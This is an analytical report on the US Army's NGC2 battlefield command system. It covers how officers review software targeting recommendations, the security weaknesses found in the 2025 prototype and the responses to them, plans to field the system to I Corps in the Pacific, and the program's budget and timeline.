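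In November 2025, Joseph Welch, the Army's lead for NGC2, argued that soldiers could quickly reject false targets because the software had already shown them where to look, so they were "not searching everywhere". That should help with false alarms, but soldiers who look only where the software directs them are more likely to miss a launcher it hasn't flagged.

Time pressure adds to the problem. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course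 changed. Unlike the Patriot crew, who thought they were under attack, an artillery officer can often ask for another look, but a strict four-minute goal would reduce that freedom.

The nearest wartime case is the use of Maven, a separate targeting system from Palantir, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven reportedly helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though many people worked in parallel and may have prepared targets beforehand. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is still unclear how far the software was at fault. Palantir also supplies software for NGC2, but NGC2 is a different system, and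 the strike isn't direct evidence of how well Lattice works. Without a record of what the approving officer saw, though, the public can't tell whether the software, the intelligence or the review failed.

### Records that would show a real check

The Army could learn a lot from how long officers spend on each recommendation and how many they reject.

| Record | Consistent with real review | Warning sign |
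|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Longer for unclear targets | The same few seconds for every target |
| Evidence opened | Officer viewed the image and its date | Officer saw only a symbol on the map |
| Rejection rate | Close to the software's actual error rate | Far below it |
| Effect of volume | Decisions slow down or more staff help | Rejections fall as requests pile up |

The Army can't judge an officer's review of targets by his rejection rate alone. Suppose software scans 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are enemy launchers. It correctly flags 19 of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 vehicles, or 49. The officer gets 68 recommendations, 49 of them false, so he should reject about 72%. If he rejected only 10%, he would approve at least 42 false targets. With much better software, a 10% rejection rate could be right. The Army therefore has to establish independently what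 each target was before it can judge the officer's decisions.

It also needs to keep the image, the model version and the name of the person who approved the target. Lattice's shared map doesn't keep a history, so another part of NGC2 would have to store them. Without the model version, investigators might test a newer model that no longer makes the same mistake. Welch said soldiers' responses to recommendations also help train the models. If soldiers approve targets out of habit, the models could learn to treat their mistakes as correct.

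The most direct test would be to plant errors in the recommendations during an exercise. Evaluators could add decoys, old photographs and friendly vehicles labeled as hostile, without telling the staff which ones were false. They could then raise the number of targets per hour and count how many planted errors reached the guns.

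## Whether the system is secure

The most detailed public evidence about NGC2's security is still a leaked Army memo of 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the Army hired Anduril to build the prototype. In it, Gabriele Chiulli wrote that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk". Chiulli was chief technology officer in the Army's information office and the prototype's authorizing official, the person who decides whether the Army can accept the risk of running a system on its networks.

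### What Chiulli found

Chiulli wrote that the prototype had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Most of the published detail comes from a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

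Anyone with a valid login to the prototype could open every application and all the data, so a fuel clerk could have read the division's intelligence. A government security clearance lets people see secrets only up to a certain level, and they are supposed to see only those their work requires, but the prototype enforced neither limit.

If an enemy patrol had captured a logged-in tablet from the drone team that found the rocket launcher, the September prototype would have let the patrol open anything the tablet could reach. Proper access limits would have restricted the patrol to what the drone team needed, such as information about nearby vehicles and aircraft. Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian of the Army Cyber Institute told AFCEA that the risk of tampering rises as the software moves onto smaller devices. He was discussing "C2Next", apparently an earlier name for NGC2.

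The prototype also kept no log of what users did. If the Army had lost a tablet, it couldn't have worked out what the enemy had read, and would have had to assume the worst and change its plans. Misuse by someone with a genuine account would have been even harder to spot, because it looks like ordinary work. An intruder might also change data, for example by marking a friendly vehicle as hostile. Without a log, nobody could tell who made the change or find that person's other changes.

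The third weakness was that the platform was running software from outside companies before the Army had assessed that software's security. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three others each had over 200 possible flaws that still needed to be assessed. Automated scanners often flag problems that an attacker couldn't use, so only a few of these may be dangerous.

If each of the 40 applications at PC-C6 had produced 200 such findings, and an analyst needed 15 minutes to review each finding, the review would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a year for one person. Every update can add more findings. Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", which would probably lead to such a backlog.

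Together, these weaknesses could have let an enemy get in through a flawed application, read everything, and stay undetected. That possibility was Chiulli's main reason for the "very high risk" rating. The Army still went ahead with Ivy Sting 1 about ten days later. The decision was defensible because the exercise, as Breaking Defense reported, covered one narrow firing task on a range in Colorado, and a breach there would have done far less harm than one in the Pacific.

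### How well the replies hold up

The press reported the memo at the start of October 2025, about four weeks after Chiulli signed it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had helped the program office and the supplier sort the flaws by urgency and "put mitigations in place". *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) turned his statement into a stronger claim, because a mitigation reduces a risk without necessarily removing the flaw. For instance, the Army might cut a flawed application off from sensitive data until its maker repairs it.

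Garciga also said that most of the problems were resolved within days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. This is a secondhand summary, so his exact words may have been more careful.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", which is plausible because a software team can change a lot in four weeks. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on features that Lattice already had but the first prototype had left out. If so, Anduril could have added access limits and logging quickly. But switching on features in Lattice wouldn't repair the code in other companies' applications.

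Deciding what each of several thousand soldiers may see also takes much longer than turning on access limits. Anduril's Zach Kramer told Defense One in the same October article that the team was still working through "how you think about data governance", which normally includes those decisions.

Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Chiulli, who was rating the NGC2 platform as a whole and the outside applications on it. A secure component doesn't help much if the system around it lets every user open everything.

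All these replies come from people with a stake in the program. Garciga had the best access to the facts, but he was responsible for the Army's network security and was defending his own office's work. Executive Gov's *Leonel Garciga Steps Down as Army CIO* reports that he has since left the job. A second assessment by Chiulli's office, with a new rating, would have been the obvious way to settle the matter, but the Army doesn't appear to have published one.

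Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself. Washington Technology quotes him as saying that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that a conversation with the right people would have been easier. Talking may get flaws fixed sooner, but the Army could have done that and still kept the memo. The next authorizing official needs a written record of what was wrong and who accepted the risk.

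### The controls reported in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the Army was describing a much stricter process. The Army's Joseph Welch told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it in operations. Lt. Gen. Rey said security teams keep scanning the software afterward. These steps address Chiulli's complaint about outside applications if the Army rejects some applications. Officials say they have excluded suppliers that couldn't meet the requirements, but haven't said how many.

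Maj. Gen. Ellis argued that checking security only after the whole system was assembled "would take forever". He is right, and continuous scanning also catches flaws that an update introduces. Army leaders went further and told Axios that security had shaped the platform from the beginning. That claim is hard to reconcile with a prototype that, seven weeks into the contract, kept no logs and ran applications the Army hadn't assessed.

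Scanners look for known kinds of coding mistakes but are much worse at detecting when a correctly written application gives the wrong people access, so the Army also needs skilled people to test the system by attacking it. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said his command had assessed NGC2's cyber defenses alongside the trials over the past year and passed its findings to the developers. At Ivy Mass, 11 cyber red teams acting as enemy hackers looked for weaknesses including gaps in the network and spoofed Wi-Fi passwords, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

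The Army hasn't published what any of these teams found. The term "vulnerability assessment" can also mislead, because the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* uses it to cover work at Ivy Mass that simulated jammed and broken links, and a network that copes well with jamming can still be easy to break into.

GAO reports that after the Ivy Sting exercise of January and February 2026, the Army's evaluators listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future trials. Garciga's fixes dealt with flaws that Chiulli already knew about. The review would presumably search more widely for others, but it had still not happened five months after the memo.

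### The application that the system shut off

During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically cut it off from the rest of the system while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division described the incident to Axios.

The alarm about the application is the best sign that the Army can now see some of what happens inside NGC2, which Chiulli had said it couldn't do. But Rangel's published account leaves out what the investigators concluded. If the application was compromised, the tools worked but the earlier screening had failed, and if it was harmless, the tools raised a false alarm. Either way, the alarm doesn't show how many attacks the tools miss, which evaluators can learn only by staging attacks themselves.

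If a false alarm led the tools to shut off the Artillery Execution Suite during a fire mission, the guns would stop just as they would after a successful attack. The Army therefore has to decide which applications the tools may shut off automatically, which need a person's approval first, and what soldiers should use while an application is off.

Someone also has to read the alerts. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command is training AI agents to do network defense jobs, with people checking their work. Eubank said the command treats each agent like a basic human operator and loosens its limits as it learns. The agents work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's main network, and the command hasn't said that they will monitor NGC2. If they do, each will need the same access limits and logs as a soldier.

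### Passwords and combat gloves

Strict login rules can make a system less secure, because people find ways around them. Soldiers once had to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves. Under rules like that, a crew might leave its tablet unlocked, tape the password to the case, or share one login. If soldiers shared a login, the Army could no longer tell from the logs which of them had done what.

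Soldiers now log in once, while other security controls run in the background, according to Axios. This was probably the right decision, but it makes a captured tablet more useful to an enemy, who would eventually have needed a password to keep using the old software. The background controls now have to detect an unauthorized user, and the Army hasn't explained how they do that.

A stolen tablet is harder to block when a brigade is cut off from headquarters, because the order to block it can't reach nodes that have lost their link. The tablet might keep working on those nodes. If they refused every user they couldn't check with headquarters, they would lock out the brigade's own soldiers during a fight. The brigade therefore needs a way to block devices itself. Evaluators could test this by taking an unlocked tablet during an exercise and timing how long it keeps working, first with the link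 up and then with it down.

### Fewer systems to defend, more to lose

A shared data layer gives the Army fewer systems to patch and monitor, but a breach can expose far more data. Suppose each of the 13 older command systems holds an equal share of the data and has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year, independently of the others.

| | 13 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
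| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 49% | 5% |
| Share of the data exposed by each breach | About 8% | 100% |
| Average share exposed per year | 5% | 5% |

The average loss is the same, but the shared system replaces frequent small losses with a rare and very large one. Combined data is also more useful to an enemy than the same data in pieces. An enemy would learn little from fuel deliveries alone, but with unit positions and the airspace plan as well, it could work out where the next attack will start. The shared system therefore has to be safer than each of the old ones to keep the overall risk from rising.

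NGC2 looks better when compared with the Army's actual old systems, which were neither safe nor fully separate. Fortune (2016) reported that Pentagon testers still found security weaknesses in WIN-T, the older battlefield network, after it had been improved. The testers warned that these weaknesses put the wider defense network at risk because so many systems were connected. The 5% figure for a shared system could also be too high, since the Army can concentrate its best defenders on one platform.

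Access limits matter most here because they reduce how much of the data one stolen account exposes. They are central to Zero Trust, a security strategy that requires every user and device to prove its identity and have permission before reaching any data, even from inside the network. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon wants Zero Trust in place across the department by fiscal year 2027, which began the day after the Army signed Anduril's contract. The September 2025 prototype checked users' identities but then let them see everything, so it met the identity requirement but not the permission requirement.

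### What an outsider should ask for

| Evidence | What it should include | Published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Date, expiry, conditions and the parts of NGC2 it covers | None found |
| Follow-up to Chiulli's memo | A new rating and the status of each finding | None found |
| Independent attack tests | How far the attackers got and how soon defenders noticed | Descriptions of tests, without results |
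| Screening records | Applications rejected, and those admitted with known flaws | The procedure, without figures |
| Captured-tablet test | Time until access ends, with and without a link | None found |

An authorization to operate is the Army's formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. Neither the Army nor Anduril appears to have published one for NGC2, or any independent security results, since August 2026. Lawrence's report on the contract doesn't mention an authorization or independent results either. The Army doesn't routinely announce authorizations, so NGC2 may well have one, but a buyer should ask to see the authorization's conditions.

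The type of authorization also matters. Traditionally, officials reviewed a document of about 80 pages for each system. Under a continuous authorization, they approve the way a team builds and checks its software, and the team can then release updates without a full review each time. Garciga told Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) that one Army team had cut delivery time from 30–45 days to about a week. Faster updates let teams fix security flaws sooner, but a flaw that the automated checks miss also reaches soldiers sooner. Four Army platforms had this approval in April 2026, but Garciga didn't name them.

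An authorization for one component doesn't cover the rest of the system. Palantir has a provisional authorization for PFCS Forward that its customers can reuse. According to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward*, this shortens the customers' own approval process, which means they still need approval. An NGC2 built partly from approved products would also need its own approval.

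Anduril's contract may also have needed a cybersecurity endorsement. A policy memo from the U.S. Army (2025) requires some programs to get one at least 30 days before events such as a contract award. If the rule applied to this contract, someone had to sign the endorsement by 31 August 2026. The Army could confirm whether this happened without revealing any weakness in the system.

The need to keep the details of a flaw secret is a poor reason to withhold every result. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which tests weapons independently of the programs that buy them, publicly reported that the WIN-T network had weaknesses but did not describe them. DOT&E has also said publicly when it can't reach a verdict, as with a US Cyber Command program for which it had too little data to judge resilience to cyberattack.

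DOT&E published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* in March 2026. On the same timetable, its report on fiscal year 2026, when every trial from Ivy Sting 2 to PC-C6 took place, would appear in early 2027. Even a short entry on NGC2 would be the first public assessment of the system's security from outside the Army and its suppliers.

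## Moving from two divisions to I Corps

When the Army signed the contract in September 2026, I Corps already commanded both of the divisions that had tested NGC2. The 4th Infantry Division had moved there from III Armored Corps in December 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division Reassigned to America’s First Corps* (2025). The Army still has to switch the 25th Infantry Division to Anduril's data layer, equip the corps's other two divisions, which had no prototype, and connect all four to the corps headquarters.

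### The steps of fielding

Fielding is the Army's term for giving a unit new equipment and preparing the unit to use it. Fielding NGC2 has seven steps, some of which overlap.

| Step | What happens | Evidence that it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Agree needs | The unit, the Army and suppliers list the applications, radios and computers required | The list gives quantities, and the commander accepts it |
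| Deliver software | Engineers install the data layer, create accounts and connect existing data | Staff use it for daily work |
| Deliver hardware | Technicians fit radios, antennas and servers | Every vehicle and command post on the list can connect |
| Train | Soldiers learn to use, set up and repair the system | They fix common faults alone |
| Turn in old equipment | The unit hands back what NGC2 replaces | The old system is off and gone |
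| Exercise | The unit fights with the system in the field | Evaluators have recorded the faults |
| Correct | Suppliers repair the faults | The unit has tested the repairs |

At the end of July 2026, the Army hadn't finished the first step. Gen. LaNeve told DefenseScoop that it still had to look at its limited resources and work out a "basis of issue", the rule for how many of each item a unit receives. The software step may be easier in I Corps than elsewhere because the corps has its own Data Warfare Team. The U.S. Army's *America's First Corps* describes the team as engineers and data scientists who convert data to a common format and build tools for the commander. They could find faults without waiting for Anduril, but someone will have to connect their existing tools to Lattice or retire them.

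Training has gone well in at least one unit. Sgt. Maj. Kevin Huff of the 4th Division's signal battalion said four soldiers, none above sergeant, "did something that used to require a chief" (a senior technical specialist), according to the U.S. Army. But his soldiers had months of practice with company engineers nearby. Lacdan (2026) reported in *LANPAC 2026* that Maj. Gen. Matthew Cogbill, who commands the 11th Airborne Division in Alaska, wants everyone to learn to work with data through repeated practice. His division will have less time to practice than the 4th had, since officials expect later units to adopt NGC2 faster.

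Handing back old equipment takes space and paperwork. The U.S. Army's *ERDS* describes a support battalion that had more than 6,800 pieces of excess equipment to remove and needed three months to get rid of about half of its old stock. Most of that probably had nothing to do with command networks, but old radios and servers need the same storage and record-keeping.

The last step may continue indefinitely. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who runs the Army's command and network programs, said in Breaking Defense's *Army wants to field all 11 divisions NGC2 capabilities in five-year window* (2026) that the Army was moving to "a continuous delivery model". Each unit that receives NGC2 will also test whatever new technology has appeared that year. This keeps the equipment current, but I Corps will be testing new products while learning the basic system. If a new radio and a software update arrive in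 the same month and connections start to drop, finding the cause will take longer.

### Hardware first in Texas, software first in the Pacific

III Armored Corps began receiving NGC2 equipment in September 2026, a month before I Corps was due to start. The two corps are getting opposite ends of the system first.

| | III Armored Corps | I Corps |
|---|---|---|
| Layers planned | Transport and infrastructure for now | Full stack |
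| First deliveries | Antennas, network tools and servers | Software |
| Start | September 2026 | Planned for October 2026 |
| Old network | Handing in WIN-T | No turn-in date published |
| Likely early benefit | Better connections | Better sharing of data between staffs |

The U.S. Army says it still planned in July 2025 to use III Corps headquarters as a prototype unit. The plan made sense when the 4th Division belonged to that corps, and the division's move may be one reason the Army changed it. An Army official told Lawrence that III Armored Corps would adopt the data and application layers "when fielded", without giving a date. The corps is collecting and training on its new equipment at the same sites where it hands in WIN-T, which should save soldiers some trips and keep the old network from staying in use.

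I Corps will start with software because, as Joseph Welch said at PC-C6, headquarters are easier to supply than units near the front. A headquarters has a few large sites with reliable power and staff who work at computers all day, while each vehicle in a brigade needs a mount, a power supply and an antenna. If a brigade had 300 vehicles and a team of technicians could fit out one a day, ten teams would need 30 working days, even with every vehicle in the motor pool and no parts missing. Once installed, the equipment starts to wear out from heat, mud and vibration, as the desert trial showed.

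Starting at headquarters is sensible, but it could make the early results look better than they are. If a company on an island still reports its fuel by voice radio, somebody has to type the number in before Lattice can share it, so the corps commander would see old information on a tidy screen. III Armored Corps, by contrast, can move data faster, but its staffs still use separate systems. Until front-line units have all four layers, both corps will have to retype a rocket launcher's location to pass it from a drone to the guns.

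### Four divisions and an ocean

In the release that Lawrence quoted, Anduril called the Pacific "a significantly harder operational problem" than the prototype work. The company is right, though it has an interest in making its job sound difficult. *LANPAC* (Lacdan, 2026), an official military article, names the corps's four divisions and their bases, but mistakenly calls the Alaskan one an infantry division.

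| Division | Headquarters | Starting point for NGC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4th Infantry | Fort Carson, Colorado | Anduril's full-stack prototype |
| 7th Infantry | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | No prototype |
| 11th Airborne | Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Alaska | No prototype |
| 25th Infantry | Schofield Barracks, Hawaii | C2 Fix equipment, switching from Lockheed's data layer to Anduril's |

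Because of this uneven start, the Army could truthfully say that two of the four divisions have NGC2 before Anduril does any new work. The 7th and 11th are a better measure of progress. Neither was among the three divisions that received C2 Fix, so they may need more new hardware than the 25th did.

The 7th Division is also changing. The U.S. Army's *7th ID conducts redesignation ceremony* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 the division merged with the 1st Multi-Domain Task Force, a unit with long-range missiles and electronic warfare equipment. The new headquarters is developing what it calls a "cross-domain contact layer", a way of combining sensors, weapons, networks and software. This isn't one of NGC2's four layers, and the Army hasn't explained how it will connect to them. The staff are still working out what the new headquarters does, which makes it hard to agree on what it needs.

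I Corps also has brigades that belong to no division, which handle rocket artillery, intelligence, communications and engineering. If the 25th Division finds a target that only the corps's rockets can reach, the rocket brigade needs the data too. DefenseScoop reported from Fort Campbell in 2024 that an earlier Army plan had equipped selected brigades first and left their supporting units on older systems. The Army then began equipping whole divisions, and for I Corps it will have to equip the separate brigades as well.

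Distance makes each of these problems worse. At Ivy Mass, the 4th Division worked across two training areas in Colorado, so an engineer could drive to a broken server. The corps headquarters is in Washington state, about 2,700 miles by air from Hawaii and more than 6,500 miles from the Philippines. The U.S. Army says the region spans 17 time zones. An engineer based in Washington may have to take two flights and a boat to reach a broken server.

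Longer routes also tend to have more parts that can fail. Suppose a report from an island crosses four links on its way to Washington, and each link works 95% of the time. If the links fail independently, the whole route works about 81% of the time. A route with two such links would work about 90% of the time. The Army can add spare routes, but each one requires more equipment to carry and maintain.

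The corps rarely works alone. It trains in 21 countries, has a Canadian general among its deputy commanders, and commands foreign forces when it deploys. Some American data cannot be shared with other countries, so every record needs a label showing which countries may see it. A wrong label could hide a nearby enemy from an Australian unit or expose an American intelligence source. The first prototype let every user see everything, so the access rules I Corps will depend on are at most a year old.

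I Corps has a useful baseline in Operation Courage Lethality, which it ran in April 2026 with units in Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Hawaii, Alaska and Australia. Marshall (2026), in *I Corps validates multi-domain fires during Operation Courage Lethality*, quotes an officer who said air defenders had cut the time from detection to decision to about seven seconds. The article doesn't mention NGC2, so it gives no basis for crediting the system with that figure. If the corps repeated the exercise with the new data layer and timed the same tasks, it could fairly compare the old way of working with the new one.

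### When an island loses its satellite link

In a hypothetical case, 60 soldiers are on a Philippine island with a radar, two anti-ship missile launchers, and a small computer running Lattice. Their division headquarters is in Hawaii and the corps headquarters is in Washington state. At 10:00 an enemy jams the island's only satellite link. At 10:02 the island's radar picks up a vessel that nobody there can identify. At 10:04 the Philippine navy tells the division that one of its patrol boats has turned toward the island. The division marks the boat as friendly and orders the outpost to hold fire.

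By 10:10 the three places have different pictures.

| Information | Corps headquarters | Division headquarters | Island outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel on the island's radar | Missing | Missing | Visible, but unidentified |
| The Philippine boat's new course | Visible | Visible | Missing |
| The order to hold fire | Visible | Visible | Missing |
| The outpost's live position | May have expired | May have expired | Visible |

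The vessel and the patrol boat are the same ship. The division knows whose ship it is but doesn't know that the outpost is tracking it. The outpost has the ship on its radar and has no reason to think it is friendly. The soldiers could therefore fire on an ally even if Lattice is working as designed on all three computers.

The corps can't help because it gets its information about the island through the same broken link, and its staff may not realize there is a problem. If the Army uses the five-minute expiry time in Anduril's sample settings, the outpost will disappear from the maps in Hawaii and Washington by about 10:05. A staff officer needs to know at once whether the soldiers have moved, died or lost their connection.

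A slow long-range radio would be enough to prevent the accident if the system used it well. At 2,400 bits per second, a 200-character warning about the patrol boat takes less than a second to send, while a five-megabyte photograph takes more than four and a half hours. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand that identifications and hold-fire orders are sent first, and the software has to switch to the backup without an engineer's help. The 25th Division was still switching paths by hand in February 2026.

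I Corps could rehearse this case with few resources by disconnecting a real outpost without warning. Evaluators would measure how long each headquarters took to notice and how long the hold-fire order took to arrive by another route.

### Converting the 25th Division

The nearest deadline is for the 25th Division in Hawaii, which Anduril hoped to finish converting by the end of 2026. Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*, reported that the Army had the same target. By early December, neither the Army nor the companies appeared to have announced that the conversion was complete or late. The Army doesn't usually announce software installations, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence of trouble.

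"Complete" could mean that Anduril had installed Lattice on the division's servers while most applications still got their data from Lockheed's software. It could also mean that Anduril had moved the applications but kept Lockheed's layer running as a backup, or that the division had switched off Lockheed's layer and fired its howitzers without it. Only the last would show that the division can rely on Anduril's product.

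The division could show this in the later Lightning Surge exercises. Three of the six were still to come when the Army chose Anduril's data layer on 22 June, and the Army said that both divisions would adopt common components as the exercises went on. A report on one of those exercises would answer most of the question if it named the data layer in use and compared the number of failed fire missions with February's.

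If the conversion goes well, many soldiers will hardly notice it, because they will keep their handheld devices and most of their applications while the underlying software changes. The division's data specialists will have more to learn, but they could get help from Colorado. I Corps was already sharing lessons on command systems with both prototype divisions in October 2025, according to Defense News' *I Corps adapts to meet modern challenges in the Indo-Pacific* (2025). Soldiers who have run Lattice in the field can also teach the 7th and 11th Divisions later, including which shortcuts work.

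### Deliveries so far and the question of money

In August 2026 Welch said that NGC2 would expand to I Corps later that year, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026). In September an Army official said the first software would arrive in October. As of early December, the Army did not appear to have confirmed that the software had arrived or said which headquarters would get it first.

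Lt. Gen. Matthew McFarlane, the corps commander, made the most recent public comment on the timetable on 13 October, when reporters asked him about the wish to have NGC2 across the corps by the end of fiscal year 2027 (30 September 2027). "Scaling and speed up is based on resources available," he said, adding, "That's not in my job jar." *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) explained that the resources included money, and that the Senate had still not passed the annual defense authorization bill.

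McFarlane will use the system but doesn't control its purchase, so he declined to promise a date. He didn't announce a delay, but his answer means that September 2027 is a hope rather than a commitment. The Army had already ordered the first data-layer work under Anduril's contract, so a funding shortage would probably affect the radios and computers for front-line units more than the headquarters software.

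The Army's earlier plans also make the date look ambitious. In February 2026, officials told Breaking Defense that the Army had budgeted for one division beyond the 4th and 25th to receive the full stack in fiscal 2027. Taylor separately spoke of starting to deliver two divisions' worth of equipment in 2027. I Corps has two divisions without NGC2, so both sets would have to go there, arrive early, and work well enough for the soldiers to finish training by September. The 4th Division took a year to get from its prototype agreement to PC-C6, and at Ivy Mass, ten months in, only two of its brigades and some supporting units had the full stack. Later units should move faster because the first two have found many of the faults. Even so, fielding the full stack in all four divisions by September 2027 is probably unrealistic, although having the data software in the main headquarters by then is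 a realistic goal.

### Signs of trouble in the units

Running the old and new systems side by side for a few weeks is prudent because it gives the unit a fallback. It becomes a problem when nobody knows when the old system will be retired. Staff then have to enter the same report twice, and the two maps begin to differ. Visitors to a command post could ask which map the commander would trust if the two showed a launcher in different places.

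Company engineers should also be there at the start, but their number should fall after each exercise as soldiers take over setup and repairs. If Anduril or Lockheed still needs as many people in Hawaii at the end of 2027 as it did a year earlier, soldiers haven't really taken over the system, and units on remote islands will struggle. Counting the faults soldiers fixed without calling a company would show whether they can run the system themselves better than a training certificate would.

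A paper map or whiteboard is harder to interpret, because a careful unit keeps one in case the power fails. The order in which soldiers update their maps is more revealing. The whiteboard is a backup if a sergeant changes the tablet first and then copies the change over. If he writes on the whiteboard first and updates the tablet when he has time, the unit has gone back to its old way of working, and everyone who relies on Lattice gets updates late.

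## What the whole program costs and who checks it

Lt. Gen. McFarlane said the pace in I Corps would depend on resources, and most of those resources are outside Anduril's contract. The Army asked Congress for about $3.8 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2027. Spread evenly over its term, the contract's ceiling is $360 million a year, about a tenth of that request.

### Two years of requests

Press reports round the same fiscal 2027 request differently, as $3.7 billion, $3.78 billion or almost $4 billion. Breaking Defense's *Army unveils sweeping XM30 push, $4B bet on NGC2* gives the most precise figure, $3.78 billion, and Munoz's *Pentagon budget 2027* gives $3.7 billion. Both figures include C2 Now, a related effort to replace units' old WIN-T network equipment.

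GAO and the Army counted the program's fiscal 2026 funding differently. GAO added up the Army's budget documents and got $3.31 billion, while the Army's own figures came to about $2.95 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Army plans to spend roughly $3B on next-gen command and control*. The Army's total appears to include software, even though it matches GAO's figure for transport and infrastructure alone. The breakdown an Army spokesperson gave DefenseScoop includes $345 million for data and applications, and its parts add up to about $3.03 billion. GAO's figures are only about $10 million higher than that breakdown for software, but about $270 million higher for transport and infrastructure combined. GAO probably counted some hardware budget lines that the Army left out.

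The 2027 request is 28% higher than the Army's figure for 2026 but only 14% higher than GAO's.

| Layer | Fiscal 2026 request (GAO) | Fiscal 2027 request (Breaking Defense) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | $215 million | $488 million | +127% |
| Data | $140 million | $306 million | +119% |
| Infrastructure | $1,211 million | $1,360 million | +12% |
| Transport | $1,742 million | $1,360 million | −22% |
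| Not assigned to a layer | None | About $265 million | |
| Total | $3,308 million | $3,780 million | +14% |

The unassigned $265 million probably covers part or all of C2 Now. If GAO counted similar equipment under transport in 2026, the drop in the transport layer is smaller than it looks. The growth in software is more certain, because GAO and the Army nearly agree on the 2026 software amount.

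Reaching the $1.8 billion ceiling on Anduril's contract would take $360 million a year, more than the $306 million that the Army requested for the whole data layer in 2027. The base period's $162.8 million also exceeds the $140 million requested for data in 2026, when the Army had prototypes to pay for as well. The Army can spread the cost, since GAO notes that research money is available for two years and procurement money for three. To reach the ceiling, though, it would have to increase the data budget again or use later options to buy things other than data software, and neither is unlikely.

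Most of the remaining money buys equipment. As of June 2025, the Army planned to use up to 23 kinds of hardware in NGC2, including handheld devices and radios for vehicles and foot soldiers. Breaking Defense reports that the 2027 request would let the Army field the full stack to two divisions that year, buy it for three more divisions that would receive it in fiscal 2028, and buy about half of the C2 Now hardware due in those two years.

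An Army spokesperson called the 2026 funding a "zero sum" realignment, meaning that the Army took the money from its existing plans. According to GAO, a budget group found $1.2 billion in 2026 and over $11 billion in later years in the Army's accounts that could be moved to NGC2. So NGC2 competes with other Army programs for money, and supporters of those programs have a reason to want some of that $11 billion back.

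All these figures are requests. Neither GAO's report nor the press coverage gives the amount Congress appropriated for NGC2 in 2026. For 2027, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* reports that both armed services committees backed the president's overall defense request. However, the annual defense authorization bill only sets policy and recommends amounts, and Congress provides the money in separate appropriations laws.

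### Nineteen divisions or eleven

The Army's published timetable has become longer and covers fewer divisions.

| When | Goal |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Two and a half years for a process that used to take decades |
| October 2025 | 19 divisions in 30 months |
| May 2026 | 11 active divisions in five years |
| August 2026 | 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 |

Gen. James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, set out the first of these goals at a public event that DefenseScoop covered. The 4th Infantry Division hadn't yet received its prototype.

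The counts probably cover different units, since the National Guard's eight divisions would account for the difference between 19 and 11. The goals may also describe different work. GAO uses "30-month replacement strategy" for removing old transport and infrastructure equipment, which is much less work than giving a division all four layers. If the October goal referred to that removal, the Army may still intend to meet it, and delivering all four layers was always going to take longer. The Guard's place in the current plan is unclear, and a Guard division without NGC2 would have trouble sharing data with the active divisions it fought beside.

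The Army has said it will equip two or three divisions a year. Whether that is fast enough depends on whether a corps headquarters counts toward that total. Officials gave GAO a yearly cost based on equipping two "units", which could be divisions or corps.

| What the Army must equip | At two a year | At three a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 divisions | 5.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 11 divisions and four corps | 7.5 years | 5 years |

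The Army has six years from October 2026 to the end of fiscal 2032. If it equips two divisions a year, it would finish six months early, but if the corps count toward that rate too, it would finish in spring 2034. Leaving out the 4th Division, which already has its equipment, would save only six months.

The near-term plan is faster than two units a year. GAO lists I Corps headquarters, the 7th Infantry Division and further work on the 25th for fiscal 2027, and the budget request would add three divisions in 2028. If all of this happens, six divisions and one corps will have NGC2 by September 2028. The Army would then have four years to equip the other five divisions and three corps, or two units a year. So the 2032 goal is feasible in theory, if the first two years go as planned and Congress keeps funding the program.

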